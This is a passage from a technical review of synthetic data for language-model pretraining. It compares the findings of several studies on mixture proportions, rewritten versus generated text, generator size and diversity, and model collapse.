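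The choice of target also helps explain why a synthetic share of 30% worked best in one study and 60% or more in the other. Question-and-answer text resembles a benchmark more than a book. In Niklaus and colleagues' results, filtered web text alone scored 11.8, and replacing a tenth of it with synthetic text raised the score to 15.1. Raising the synthetic share from 10% to 90% added only 1.6 more. The table format scored 18.7 points higher than the strongest web corpus on SQuAD, a reading test, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resemble the test. In one sweep in *Continually self-improving AI*, loss on ordinary text kept improving as synthetic documents were added, while most question-answering scores peaked at 75 billion synthetic tokens.

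Kang and colleagues measured a distance to the target, the KL divergence between word frequencies in the training and test texts. Web text came closest, but mixtures with rewritten text gave lower loss. This is evidence against choosing a mixture by matching word frequencies, and it gives no support to the cancellation explanation at the level of single words. It is weaker evidence about discrepancies in general, because this distance ignores word order. A copy of the test set with all its words shuffled would have a distance of zero but be useless for training.

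Neither study calculated a generalization bound. Kang and colleagues fitted curves of loss against data and model size to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and the curves predicted the loss at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%. The curves extrapolate measured losses and do not use a measure of discrepancy between the training and target distributions.

### Rewritten and freely generated text

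The effect of synthetic data depends on how it is generated as well as how much is used. Kang and colleagues generated an outline for each textbook from a web page, then generated the chapters from the outline alone. Models trained only on these textbooks had a notably higher loss than models trained on web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds continued to do worse. For rewritten pages, one third and two thirds gave similar results.

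Niklaus and colleagues found a similar difference among published data sets. Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks and stories, scored 10.3 on their benchmarks. Two large collections of rewritten web pages scored about 13.5, close to the best web corpus's 13.8. The data sets also differ in their generators and source texts, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Kang and colleagues.

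Differences in coverage may explain these results. A rewritten page keeps the subject and most of the facts of the original, so the range of topics stays close to the web's. A chapter written from an outline takes its details from the generator, which may repeat common facts and omit rare ones. This is an inference, because neither study measured coverage of facts.

A stronger generator didn't reliably produce better training data. Kang and colleagues got better results from a generator with 8 billion parameters than from one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues found that gains mostly stopped at 1 billion parameters.

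In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, variety in the synthetic data seemed to matter more than correctness. When asked for mathematics problems, the model Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same ten characters, while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's arithmetic was right in 57% of equations, against 79% for Qwen 3, but its data led to a higher average score across the four formats, 16.6 against 14.5. This fits the theory of density ratios, in which a source that is too narrow does more damage than one that is too wide. But the researchers measured how similar the outputs were to each other, not how far they were from the target. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, which could explain part of its lead.

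### Model collapse after one round and after many

Much of the worry about synthetic data comes from experiments on chains of models, each trained on the previous model's output. Ilia Shumailov and co-workers called the resulting decline "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2024. Shidani and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that quality or diversity deteriorates over the rounds unless enough fresh real data is added.

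Suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 real numbers by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new numbers from the fit, fit again to those, and repeat. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, because maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the variance on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37% of the original, and rare values have almost disappeared. If half the numbers in every round are fresh real ones, the expected variance settles at about 98.7% of the true value.

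Later work moved towards this second case. Shidani and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which repeated training on mixed data stayed stable, as long as the first model was accurate and the proportion of real data was high enough. Pretraining with synthetic text also usually involves a single round, in which one existing generator rewrites or supplements human text.

For that single round, Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, and their fitted curves project a lower final loss for every mixture than for web text alone. In the analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, even 1% of flawed data leaves a permanent error, but they compare the mixture with real data drawn from the target itself. Kang and colleagues compare it with unfiltered web text, which has a permanent error of its own on books and papers. Any harm would probably also be hard to see, because the earlier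 limit on log loss is only 0.0008 per token for a 500-token text when a third of the mixture is synthetic.

The textbooks did worse, and Kang and colleagues regard the higher loss at small data budgets as largely consistent with predictions of collapse. A mismatch between the textbooks and the test texts would produce the same result without collapse. Their experiments don't test a chain of models, since no model in the study learned from the output of another model in the study.
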